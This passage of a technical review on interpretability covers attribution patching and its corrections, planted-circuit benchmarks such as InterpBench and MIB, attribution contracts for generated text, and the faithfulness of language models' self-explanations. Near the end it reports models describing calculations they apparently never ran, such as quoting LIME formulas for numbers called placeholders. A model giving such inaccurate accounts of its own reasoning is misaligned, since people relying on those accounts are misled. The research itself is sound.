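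The correction helps much less on factual statements. Going from one step to five should reduce the bound on the remaining error 25-fold, but on Gemma-2-9B the error fell only from 57.0% to 56.9%. Either the output changes very abruptly somewhere along the path, or much of this error comes from something other than curvature, such as the estimate and the measurement covering different things. The published results don't show which.

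The score is also a rough filter for bad estimates. Among 3,600 heads and neurons of Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

On GPT-2 small, correcting only flagged components achieved 97% of the improvement from correcting all of them, with a reported 28% of the computation. This saving is doubtful because the score used for flagging and the one-step correction use the same second-order term. Once the analyst has calculated that term, the correction takes no further computation. Flagging is more useful for deciding which components need the multi-step correction or a real patch.

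Calculating the correction term separately for each component takes one forward and two backward passes, more than the single forward pass of a real patch. The method is fast because Zhang and Wang extract the corrections for all components from one joint calculation. For Pythia-410M, this took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 seconds for attribution patching. But a joint calculation mixes in interactions between components. If M = a × b and both values go from 0 to 1, patching either one alone changes nothing, yet the joint calculation gives each a correction of 0.5. An analyst who needs the exact effect of a few components is better off patching them.

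In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) analyze patching using the gradient halfway between the two values. For a − 2a², the gradient at 0.5 is −1, which gives the true effect without a second derivative. This works for any function with constant curvature. Inside a network, however, each component has its own halfway point, so recalculating the gradients takes more computation than patching.

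### Learning from a few exact measurements

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (October 2026) proposed patching some components and using the results to correct the estimates for the rest. Their method relies on the finding that, on a given prompt, the errors in the estimates for many components tend to have the same sign. The analyst patches a small sample of components, chosen from across the range of estimates, and shifts every unmeasured estimate by the median error. If three sampled components have true effects that are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 below their estimates, the analyst lowers all the other estimates by 0.2. The analyst uses the rest of the patching budget on the components with the largest estimates.

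In tests on neurons in Gemma-2-9B, with 256 real patches per layer, the method had a lower average error than using the same computing time only on the largest estimates. The reduction was 17% for names, 20% for matching verbs to subjects and 26% for facts. On Qwen3-32B, the reductions were 14% to 18%.

The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead calculated the shift from the components with the largest estimates, the error rose in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled for names on Gemma-2-9B. Analysts often patch only their top candidates, but the errors in those components poorly predict the errors elsewhere.

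The shift also does little to improve a ranking. It moves all the unmeasured estimates by the same amount, so their order from most positive to most negative stays the same. Both approaches already found nearly all of the ten largest effects on Gemma-2-9B. It does make the estimates more accurate, which matters if an analyst wants to add up or compare effects.

A second version learns each component's typical error from earlier prompts and uses it to correct that component's average effect on new prompts. For factual statements, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% on two models. For names on Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52%. The measurements had mainly covered large estimates, which Zhang and colleagues consider a likely cause.

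### Two robot models

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) compares estimates with measurements in two models that generate robot movements from camera images and a written instruction. The researchers changed the instructions, for example by replacing "left" with "right", and patched the attention output of layers in the part of each model that generates movements. They measured how far the predicted movement was from a recorded demonstration.

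| Model | Correlation of effects | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |

For GR00T N1.7, the estimates were an excellent substitute for patching. For π0.5, neither correlation between estimated and measured effects was distinguishable from zero. The worst conflicts were in four layers where attribution patching estimated positive effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013, but the measured effects were negative and far larger in magnitude, from about −0.05 to −0.35. Excluding layers where the signs differed raised the rank correlation only to 0.251.

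Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear effects build up between the early layers and the output. The output measure may also have contributed, because squared error is almost flat when the prediction is nearly right. If a prediction is off by 0.01 and a patch moves it 0.5 further away, the gradient estimate of the rise in squared error is 0.01, but the actual rise is 0.26. The output measure can't be the whole explanation, since the researchers used the same one for GR00T N1.7. A reliability score for each layer would help show how much of the conflict comes from curvature.

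### Checks before trusting a gradient-based ranking

Attribution patching's good result on GR00T N1.7 would have been a poor reason to trust its estimates for π0.5, so an analyst needs to test the method on the model and the kind of input change under study. The simplest test is to patch a random sample of components and compare the signs and sizes of the measured effects with the estimates. A low correlation, or many reversed signs, is a reason to reject the ranking.

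An analyst should also patch the highest-ranked components before making claims about them. Kramár and colleagues treat this as a standard step because it exposes every component that ranks high by mistake, but it cannot reveal an important one that ranks low. Patching a small random sample will probably miss such a component too. If one component in a thousand matters, 50 random patches have only a 5% chance of including one that does.

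Kramár and colleagues look for missed components by patching many random groups of the remaining components. For each component, they compare the average effect of the groups that include it with the average effect of those that don't. If a missed component has an effect of 3, the first average should be about 3 higher. They use these differences to calculate an upper limit on the effect of any component the ranking missed. The calculation assumes that effects roughly add up, so strong interactions, such as those between a component and its backup, can make the limit unreliable.

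The estimates also tend to be worse for larger components. In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 small, they were good for individual attention heads but bad for the whole residual stream and the first MLP. Kramár and colleagues expect gradients to work better for heads and neurons than for whole layers, because patching a larger component usually makes a larger change. A model has few enough layers that, on a short prompt, an analyst can patch them all instead of estimating.

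## Transformers with a known circuit inside

Activation patching can serve as a check on attribution patching because both are meant to compute the same number. A circuit is the small set of components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. If two methods find different circuits in an ordinary language model, there is no similar check, because nobody knows the true circuit.

Researchers used to compare automatic methods with circuits that people had worked out by hand, mainly the one GPT-2 small uses to complete the sentences about John and Mary. In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) found this circuit to be an unreliable reference, because some components outside it affected the output more than some inside it. They avoided the problem by choosing a circuit first and then building a transformer that implements it, much as other researchers plant shortcuts in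 image classifiers.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) wrote *Tracr*, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose instructions correspond to operations that transformers can perform. Some instructions change the value at each position of a text separately, and Tracr turns these into MLPs. Others select positions and average their values, and Tracr turns these into attention heads.

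Their main example, frac_prevs, computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". It needs two steps:

is_x = 1 if the token is "x", otherwise 0

frac_prevs = average of is_x over this position and all earlier ones

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiled model has two layers, each with an attention part and an MLP. The first MLP computes is_x and the second attention part computes the average, while the other two parts do nothing. The circuit therefore has four connections: from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to the second attention part, from the input to the second attention part (which needs the positions), and from the second attention part to the output.

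Tracr reserves separate parts of the residual stream for the variables is_x and frac_prevs, and most of the compiled model's weights are zero. Trained networks are very different, so a method that works on a compiled model may not work on a trained one.

### Training a network to follow the program

Gupta and colleagues therefore train a new transformer to follow the compiled program. They assign each step to a component, for example is_x to the first MLP and the averaging to one of several heads in the second layer. They then patch the program and the network in the same way and train the network to give the same answer as the program.

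If the program runs on "xacx" but takes its is_x values from "axxa", those values are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the program returns 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. The network should return the same numbers when it runs on "xacx" with its first MLP's output taken from "axxa".

This technique, interchange intervention training, never tests components with no assigned step. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2. The assigned component could do the whole calculation while two other components add x and −x. The extra terms cancel in every training test, but patching either of the two components changes the output. Gupta and colleagues prevent this by also patching unassigned components during training and penalising any change in the output.

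InterpBench contains 86 networks trained in this way. Eighty-five implement Tracr programs, for tasks such as reversing a sequence or flagging spam by its keywords, and one implements a simplified version of the John and Mary circuit. Fifty-nine of the programs come from TracrBench, a collection that Thurnherr and Scheurer generated with language models. The networks' weights resemble those of normally trained networks much more closely than Tracr's do. For frac_prevs, the weight distribution in one MLP differed from that of a normally trained network by a KL divergence of 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the compiled model.

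Components outside the planted circuit can still affect the output, however. In the trained frac_prevs network, patching a circuit component changed the output on every test input, and patching any single component outside the circuit changed it on at most 9%. But when Gupta and colleagues set all the outside components to their average values at once, every output moved by 0.05 or more, and about 16% moved by more than 0.25, a large error for a fraction between 0 and 1. Most of the classification networks were much less affected. Gupta and colleagues point out that replacing many values at once can put any network in an unusual state. Another possible cause is that they patched only one outside component at a time during training, so small effects could add up and backup components could go unnoticed. For the 69 networks they added later, they patched random groups of outside components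 together to discourage backups.

### Scoring a method against the circuit

Most circuit-finding methods can rank connections by importance. Gupta and colleagues score these rankings by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random connection in the circuit ranks above a random one outside it. The compiled frac_prevs model has six nodes (the input, two attention parts, two MLPs and the output), which allow 15 forward connections, 4 of them in the circuit. If a method ranks those four 1st, 2nd, 3rd and 6th, two connections outside the circuit outrank the one in sixth place, so 2 of the 4 × 11 = 44 pairs are in the wrong order. The AUROC is then 42/44, or 0.95. A random ranking averages 0.5.

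They compared five methods. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) works backwards from the output, patching one connection at a time and deleting it if the output changes by less than a threshold. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn a mask that keeps or removes each component so that the network still does its task, with a penalty for keeping many components. An edgewise version learns a mask for connections instead.

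Edge attribution patching, or EAP, applies attribution patching to the connections between components. It multiplies the change in the sending component's value by the gradient at the receiving component's input. EAP-IG, based on Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs, which reduces the error when the output does not change linearly between them.

| ACDC compared with | p-value | Probability that ACDC scores higher |
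|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.56 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.028 | 0.54 |

These results come from the 16 main networks out of the 86. ACDC clearly beat plain EAP and the original version of subnetwork probing, which earlier comparisons on hand-made circuits could not separate from ACDC. Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but the lack of a statistically significant difference across 16 networks (p = 0.099) does not establish that the two are equal. ACDC's lead over the edgewise version of subnetwork probing counts as significant, although it was no larger than its lead over EAP-IG.

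Two features of the test may have helped ACDC. The original version of subnetwork probing selects components, so Gupta and colleagues counted a connection as selected if the components at both ends were kept. Under this rule, even a perfect selection of components in the frac_prevs example would include two false connections, from the input to the output and from the first MLP to the output. Gupta and colleagues also found that the gradients in their networks were very small, perhaps because they had trained the networks to perfect scores. Plain EAP relies on the gradient at one point, so it may have failed because of how they planted the circuits.

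### MIB and its two kinds of score

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a larger benchmark with four tasks: the John and Mary sentences, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Four of its five models are ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and nobody knows their true circuits. The fifth is a small transformer trained on the John and Mary task using the InterpBench method. It is the only model that gets an AUROC, because it is the only one whose true circuit is known.

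For the others, Mueller and colleagues measure how well a circuit C reproduces the full model N when they patch everything outside it:

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

Here m is the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one, and ∅ is the model with everything patched. If the preference is 4 in the full model, 0 with everything patched and 3 with only the circuit intact, f is 0.75. They calculate f for circuits that contain between 0.1% and 100% of the connections and plot it against size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better.

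The two scores can favour different circuits, because f can exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. If one method's circuits have f = 1.5 at every size and another's have f = 0.9, the first scores better on CPR (1.5 to 0.9) and the second scores better on CMD (0.1 to 0.5), where lower is better. CPR suits someone looking for the parts that help the model succeed, and CMD suits someone who wants to explain everything the model does on the task.

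EAP-IG did best on average on both. The table compares some of the methods on the names task. It includes two versions of EAP-IG, one that takes its intermediate points between the two inputs and one that takes them between a component's own two values.

| Method | AUROC, planted circuit | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
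| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP, with average values as replacements | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, component values | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The two kinds of score rank the methods quite differently. Information flow routes looks for components with similar outputs and inputs, and doesn't patch anything. It matched one version of EAP-IG on the planted circuit but was barely better than random on Qwen-2.5. Using average values improved EAP on the planted circuit but made its circuits much worse on GPT-2 small. One planted network is too small a sample to tell which method is better when their AUROC scores are close.

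The most surprising result is that exact patching, which had the best CMD on GPT-2 small, ranked the planted connections worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples, because the method is slow, and that the effect of patching one connection doesn't always predict the effect of patching many. Either problem could produce a poor ranking, but wouldn't fully explain why true connections tended to rank below false ones. A sensible next step would be to check the signs of the connections' scores.

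A second part of MIB tests how well methods can find where a model stores an intermediate quantity, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. Distributed alignment search, which learns directions in the model's internal values from labelled examples, did best. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. The target is the researchers' hypothesis about how the model solves the task, so this part doesn't provide a known answer either.

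### Ensembles and a changing leaderboard

The 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop invited teams to compete on MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight circuit-finding methods from three teams. Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods in three ways. The parallel ensemble averages the scores from EAP and both versions of EAP-IG. The sequential ensemble uses EAP-IG scores as the starting point for a slower method that learns a mask. The hybrid averages all four sets of scores.

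The hybrid did best on CPR. On the names task, it scored 2.43 for GPT-2 small and 1.88 for Qwen-2.5, compared with 1.85 and 1.63 for EAP-IG. It improved CMD by 0.01 or less on the three model-task combinations the team submitted.

Nikankin and colleagues changed how connections are selected after scoring. They recalculated the scores on many resamples of the data, dropped connections whose sign kept changing, and reserved a share of the circuit for connections with positive scores. These changes gave excellent CMD scores in most settings but failed on the multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1, where CMD was 0.45 compared with 0.09 for plain EAP. Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output. Their method did very well on the names task in GPT-2 small (0.02) and badly on the same task in Qwen-2.5 (0.57).

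Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is the clear winner and that the best one seems to depend on the metric. These gains show that ensembles reproduce behaviour better, but we can't tell whether they find true circuits more often, because none of the submitted methods was scored on the planted circuit.

The order changed again in 2026, when *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) tested RelP, the modified backward pass from the previous section, on Llama-3.1. Averaged over the five tasks, RelP and plain EAP both had a CMD of 0.08, while EAP-IG had 0.10 or 0.16 depending on the version. RelP had the lowest CMD on the harder science questions (0.15, compared with 0.18 for EAP). The paper calls RelP the best attribution method on MIB, but it reports only the best of several RelP variants, which gives RelP a slight advantage.

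*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) introduces JuntaLearner, which is designed to account for interactions between components, and compares it with another method, MAttr, on twelve combinations of model and task. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the full model. JuntaLearner did far better on CMD, averaging about 0.24 compared with 0.92 for MAttr. Which method did better therefore depends on the score used.

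### When several circuits are correct

A good CMD score would be stronger evidence if only one circuit could achieve it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many circuits inside it reproduced its outputs without error.

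Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that behave like its steps under patching. XOR, for instance, can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". They tried two candidate algorithms, and each matched the network perfectly in several places.

Redundancy is one way two methods can return entirely different components and both score perfectly. Suppose a network calculates the same signal, 0 or 1, in components A and B and outputs the larger value. Either component alone gives every output correctly when the other is set to zero, so one method could return A and the other B.

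Méloux and colleagues discuss whether explanations need to be unique. On a pragmatic view, a circuit is good enough if it lets people predict or control the model's behaviour. An engineer could use either A or B to predict the output. But someone who wants to switch the behaviour off needs to know about both, as does an auditor who must report how the network reached its answer.

Training for InterpBench penalises the network whenever a component outside the planted circuit affects the output. This removes much of the redundancy that ordinary language models often have, which is partly why the trained networks have a fairly definite correct circuit. In an ordinary model, several circuits could be correct, and a method that finds the planted circuit in InterpBench may return only one of them.

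### Circuits that change with the prompts and the method

Even with one model and one task, the circuit a method finds depends on the prompts and settings. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a component's importance as an average over prompts, which an analyst can only estimate from a sample. They resampled the data 100 times, paraphrased the prompts, and changed the corruption and the way of combining scores, rerunning EAP and EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The circuits varied greatly under nearly all these changes.

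Not all of the variation comes from approximation. In the same study, each connection in GPT-2 small was also patched exactly, and its effect still varied widely between prompts of the same kind. If a connection has effects of 4, 0, 0 and 0 on four prompts, its mean effect is 1 and its median is 0. With a threshold of 0.5, an analyst who uses the mean includes the connection in the circuit, and one who uses the median leaves it out. Both calculate correctly, but they disagree about whether a circuit should include parts that matter only occasionally.

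In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to remove one source of variation by not using corrupted prompts. Their method looks for directions that the gradients of many paraphrases share. It roughly matched or outperformed the EAP family on twelve tasks in two small models, and its top ten components on the names task all belonged to the hand-made circuit. Gupta and colleagues consider that circuit an unreliable reference, so a test on planted circuits would be more convincing.

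The components in a circuit can depend more on the extraction method than on the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks from five language models. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in at least one of them, so two 20-component circuits that share 8 components have an overlap of 8/32 = 0.25. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Two random selections of a tenth of the components would overlap by about 0.05, so EAP-IG and RelP agree more than chance would produce, but much less than one would expect if both had found the model's mechanism for the task.

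Much of the overlap between tasks comes from MLP blocks, which made up over 90% of the EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma models. Li and Subramani tested whether these circuits are specific to their tasks by setting them to zero. Removing a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With circuits made of individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. But those neurons varied from prompt to prompt. For a typical prompt, only 3.9% of the neurons in its circuit also appeared in at least half of the other prompts' circuits. For circuits made of whole components, the figure was 88.6%.

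Two analysts could therefore name different circuits because one studied components and the other neurons. An analyst who wants to know what the model needs in general can use components, while one who wants to disrupt a single task should look at neurons. These results also suggest that a large drop in accuracy after removing a circuit does not prove the circuit is specific to its task, unless the analyst has also tried removing other tasks' circuits.

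### What a failure on a planted circuit proves

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very small and that each performs only one task, whereas a language model uses the same components for many. They defend the benchmark as a "worst-case analysis", arguing that if a method can't find the right circuit in a tiny network built around that circuit, it won't give faithful results in a leading language model.

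The argument is strong if planted circuits are easier to find in every way that matters. Their size and single purpose do make them easier to find, but their unusually small gradients may make them harder for gradient methods than circuits in a natural network. Plain EAP did badly on InterpBench, yet it found the planted circuit in MIB reasonably well, with an AUROC of 0.73, and was among the best methods on Llama-3.1. The InterpBench failure justifies checking the model under study for flat gradients, but it is a weak reason to reject EAP everywhere.

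Exact patching shows that a method can also fail when its measurements are correct. Each of its scores records the effect of patching one connection on the prompts used, but ranking connections by these separate effects was a bad way to recover that circuit, with an AUROC of 0.28. A user who only wants to know the effect of one connection can still rely on the measurement.

The defenders are right that a failure puts the burden of proof on the method's users, who should say what caused it and show that the cause is absent from their own model. A success proves less, because the real model may have backups, shared components and several adequate circuits. It also doesn't show that anyone has understood the circuit. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks test whether a method locates a circuit, not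 whether it explains what the parts do, and builds a test of such explanations on top of InterpBench. For example, an analyst could find both components of frac_prevs and still conclude that the network counts the x's, when it actually computes their share.

When two methods return different circuits for the same language model, an analyst can first test both methods on networks with planted circuits, including some with deliberate backups. If one method misses circuits that the other finds, and the cause of the failure also applies to the real model, the analyst has a reason to prefer the other method. If both succeed, the analyst has to test the real model on new prompts by patching the components unique to each circuit, one set at a time and then both together. If corrupting either set alone leaves the output unchanged but corrupting both changes it, the two circuits are parts of one redundant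 mechanism, like A and B above, and neither describes it completely.

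## Explaining one word of a language model's answer

A classifier returns one output for each input. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and every token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. If x is the prompt and y₁, …, y_T are the tokens of the answer, then

P(answer | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

The words a model has already written are both its output and part of the input for its next word, so an analyst has to decide whether an explanation can attribute a later word to them.

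*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) shows that the same method can explain the same model's answer differently depending on which text can receive credit. In its example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", and the analyst wants to explain "noir". If Integrated Gradients can assign credit to both the prompt and the words already generated, most of it goes to "Le chien est". If only the prompt can receive credit, most of it goes to "black".

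Three on/off features are enough to show how both maps can be right. Let g stand for the French words already written, b for "black" and t for the instruction to translate into French, and suppose the score for "noir" is

score = 3g + 2b(t + g − tg)

The French words add 3 because an adjective fits well after "est". "Black" adds 2 if either the instruction or the French words indicate that the answer should be in French, in which case the bracket is 1.

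| What can receive credit | French words | "black" | Instruction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt and the French words | 3.33 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 5 |
| The prompt only, with the French words left in place | none | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The scores in the second row sum to 2 because the prompt adds only 2 once the French words are there. The instruction scores 0 because the French words already show which language to use.

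### Five parts of an attribution question

Nguyen proposes that every attribution should come with a statement of five things, which the paper calls an attribution contract. For the translation, three possible contracts are:

| Part | "noir", from all the context | "noir", from the prompt | Whole answer, from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | log-probability of "noir" | log-probability of "noir" | log-probability of the sentence |
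| Held fixed | nothing | "Le chien est" | the whole answer |
| Output | "noir" | "noir" | "Le chien est noir" |
| Generation process | token by token | token by token | token by token |
| Eligible features | prompt and "Le chien est" | prompt | prompt |

Words that are held fixed stay in the input, but the method does not vary them or give them credit. The analyst also needs to state how the model generates text, because some language models don't write from left to right. A masked-diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several stages, so an analyst could also ask at which stage the model filled in "Paris" as the capital of France.

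Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for seeing most of the credit on the model's own words and concluding that the prompt didn't matter.

### The OLMoE experiments

Nguyen measured how much credit a model's own words receive, using OLMoE-1B-7B, a small public language model, and 120 questions from the Natural Questions collection. The answers were at most 16 tokens long. When every token in the context could receive attribution, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of it, the question 25%, and the system prompt (the standing instructions) 10%. The other 36% went to tokens that only mark the format of the conversation, especially one at the start of the text. The shares could be quite different in a long summary, where the model's own text is much longer.

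Nguyen then changed one part of the contract at a time and compared the rankings of the prompt tokens.

| Change | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own words eligible, or held fixed | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Raw score, or log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Raw score, or probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability, or probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The last row is surprising, because a probability and its logarithm always rise and fall together. The explanation lies in the path that Integrated Gradients follows. At any one point,

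gradient of P = P × gradient of log P

so all the features' gradients change by the same factor and their order stays the same. But P varies along the path, and using the probability gives more weight to the points where the model is already confident.

Holding the model's own words fixed changed the ranking no more than switching between versions of the score did. Numerical error may also account for some of the change in every row, because Integrated Gradients was far from accurate on this model.

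### A wrong sum and a useful ranking

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks. As the input changes along the path, the router can switch subnetworks, which makes the output jump. Gradients don't measure these jumps. For example, if an output is 2x up to x = 0.5 and 2x + 1 after that, it rises by 3 between x = 0 and x = 1. The gradient is 2 on both sides of the jump, so Integrated Gradients returns 2 however many steps it takes.

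On 60 of the questions, the attributions differed from the true change in score by a median of 47%, even with 200 steps. When Nguyen kept the original routing along the whole path, the error fell to 17%.

The attributions with free routing score poorly on completeness. But when Nguyen deleted tokens in order of attribution, the ranking did better than random orders for 91% of the answer tokens, and for 78% on the insertion test. The size of the completeness error was only weakly related to success on either test.

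Completeness and deletion tests can favour different attributions because completeness checks the sum of the scores and deletion checks their order. Suppose two features truly contribute 2 and 1. The scores (1, 2) do better on completeness because they have the right sum, while (1, 0.5) do better on deletion because they rank the features correctly. Beating a random order is a low standard, so these results show that the ranking carries information but not that it is good.

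Nguyen works at Guide Labs, which builds language models meant to be interpretable, including Steerling-8B, the second model in the study. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) claims that the model can trace any token it generates to the prompt, to human-readable concepts and to training data. On the base version of Steerling-8B, the completeness error fell from 26% at 128 steps to 18% at 256, while OLMoE's error with free routing rose and fell unpredictably. This comparison favours the company's product, and Nguyen acknowledges that the models also differ in size, design and training data. The OLMoE results don't depend on the comparison, and anyone can repeat them with public models and data.

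### Tracing credit back through the answer

In the translation example, the instruction scored 0 once the French words were held fixed, but without the instruction the model would probably not have written any French. Walker and Ewetz (2025) object in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* that prompt-only maps discard this indirect influence. Their method, CAGE, first scores how much each word of the answer depends on every earlier word, sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest to sum to 1. It then passes the scores of the model's own words back to the earlier words that influenced them.

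Suppose "noir" owes 0.6 to the French words and 0.4 to "black", and the French words owe 0.5 to the instruction and 0.5 to "The dog is". Passing the 0.6 back gives

instruction: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

"The dog is": 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

"black": 0.4

If the matrix A holds the direct influences within a text, the total influence is A + A² + A³ + …, where each successive power adds routes that are one step longer. Attention rollout does a similar calculation through the network's layers.

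Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on multi-step maths problems with irrelevant sentences added. CAGE covered the relevant sentences better than prompt-only maps in 17 of 20 comparisons. The coverage measure is based on every relevant sentence receiving a roughly equal share of the credit, which helps a method that spreads credit widely. CAGE also did better in all 80 main deletion comparisons. However, it sets negative scores to zero, which hides any word that counted against the answer.

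### A false statement in a summary

Suppose a report says that a trial enrolled 40 patients in Lyon and 60 in Paris, and a model's summary says "The Lyon site enrolled 60". An investigator who explains "60" from all the context may find that most of the credit goes to "The Lyon site enrolled". The investigator might reasonably conclude that the model made up the number from its own text, and change how the model generates summaries. Explaining "60" from the report alone, with the summary so far held fixed, might instead credit the Paris figure, and the investigator would then look at how the report presents the two numbers.

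Nguyen uses a similar case to argue that the contract determines which repair an attribution can support. The first map shows what made a number likely at that point in the sentence, and perhaps what made this particular number likely. It doesn't rule out that the report contributed to the error.

General evidence gives some support to both suspicions. *HALoGEN* (2025) sorted 100 false statements in summaries by hand and, for the more capable models, attributes 83% of them to mishandling of the source and 17% to facts brought in from outside. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, found that errors became more common towards the end of long summaries. For Llama-3.1-8B and documents of about 8,000 tokens, a measure of how well the source supported the text fell from 0.76 in the first fifth of the summary to 0.61 in the last. They link the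 decline to the model's growing attention to its own text, since Mistral-7B showed neither pattern consistently. This correlation doesn't establish that the model's own text caused the errors.

The investigator can test the Lyon case by changing 60 to 70 in the report. If the model then writes "The Lyon site enrolled 70", the number came from the Paris figure. To test the summary's influence, the investigator can rewrite its earlier words and let the model continue. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a test of this second kind, in which researchers altered one step of a correct chain of reasoning and had the model continue from there. The model reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 45% of cases, corrected the error in 27% and carried it through to a wrong answer in 28%. The last figure was 43% when the researchers sorted the results by fixed rules alone,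 without a judge's corrections.

The false word might also come from neither text. A fact the model memorised in training isn't a word in the input, so neither map can attribute the false word to it. *TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) includes such sources by tracking how a word's probability changes as each component adds to the residual stream. It divides the final probability among seven sources, including the retrieved documents, the user's query, the model's earlier words and the MLPs, where models are thought to store much of their knowledge. The seven shares sum exactly to the probability. However, the method uses attention weights to divide the attention components' share among the texts, and this step has the weaknesses described for rollout.

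### The model's account of itself

An investigator could also ask the model why it gave an answer. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues did this in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) with three language models that had to decide whether two records described the same thing, such as a camera or a book. Each model gave its decision, a score for the importance of each field, and an edited pair of records meant to reverse the decision. The researchers then measured how much of the reported importance fell on the fields that the model had edited.

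| Model | Share of importance on edited fields | Share on edited words |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 0.72–0.78 | 0.21–0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28–0.43 | 0.03–0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.06–0.34 | 0.05–0.24 |

The ranges cover three ways of prompting. Low shares don't prove that either account is false. If a model needs both the name and the address to agree before it declares a match, each might deserve half the importance, and changing the name alone would reverse the decision. Both accounts would then be right, even though the edited field held only 0.5 of the importance.

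Running the models on the edited records is a stronger test. Only 63% to 81% of the field edits reversed the model's own decision, depending on the model and prompt. The CERTA method succeeded every time because it keeps altering the record and rerunning the model until the decision reverses. Removing the fields that the models identified as important also reduced their performance less than removing the fields identified by methods that alter records and rerun the model.

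The models gave very different answers when asked how they had calculated the importance scores. ChatGPT-5's responses often said it had run LIME and quoted LIME's formulas, but several described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders". Claude described a rule of thumb based on which fields differed, and Llama's description changed from one record to the next. Teofili and colleagues conclude that none of the models had run a formal explanation method. Still, when the researchers used the self-explanations to choose which features to test, they got nearly the same quality as a full search with between a hundredth and a tenth of the tokens.

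Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, make a stronger case for self-explanations. They had other models predict how a model would answer a slightly different question, with and without its explanation of the original answer, and calculated

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the gain is 0.05/0.20 = 25%. Across 18 models, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information an outside observer lacks.

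However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of "not taking active measures". When the men and women switched places, it chose to swerve into the men.

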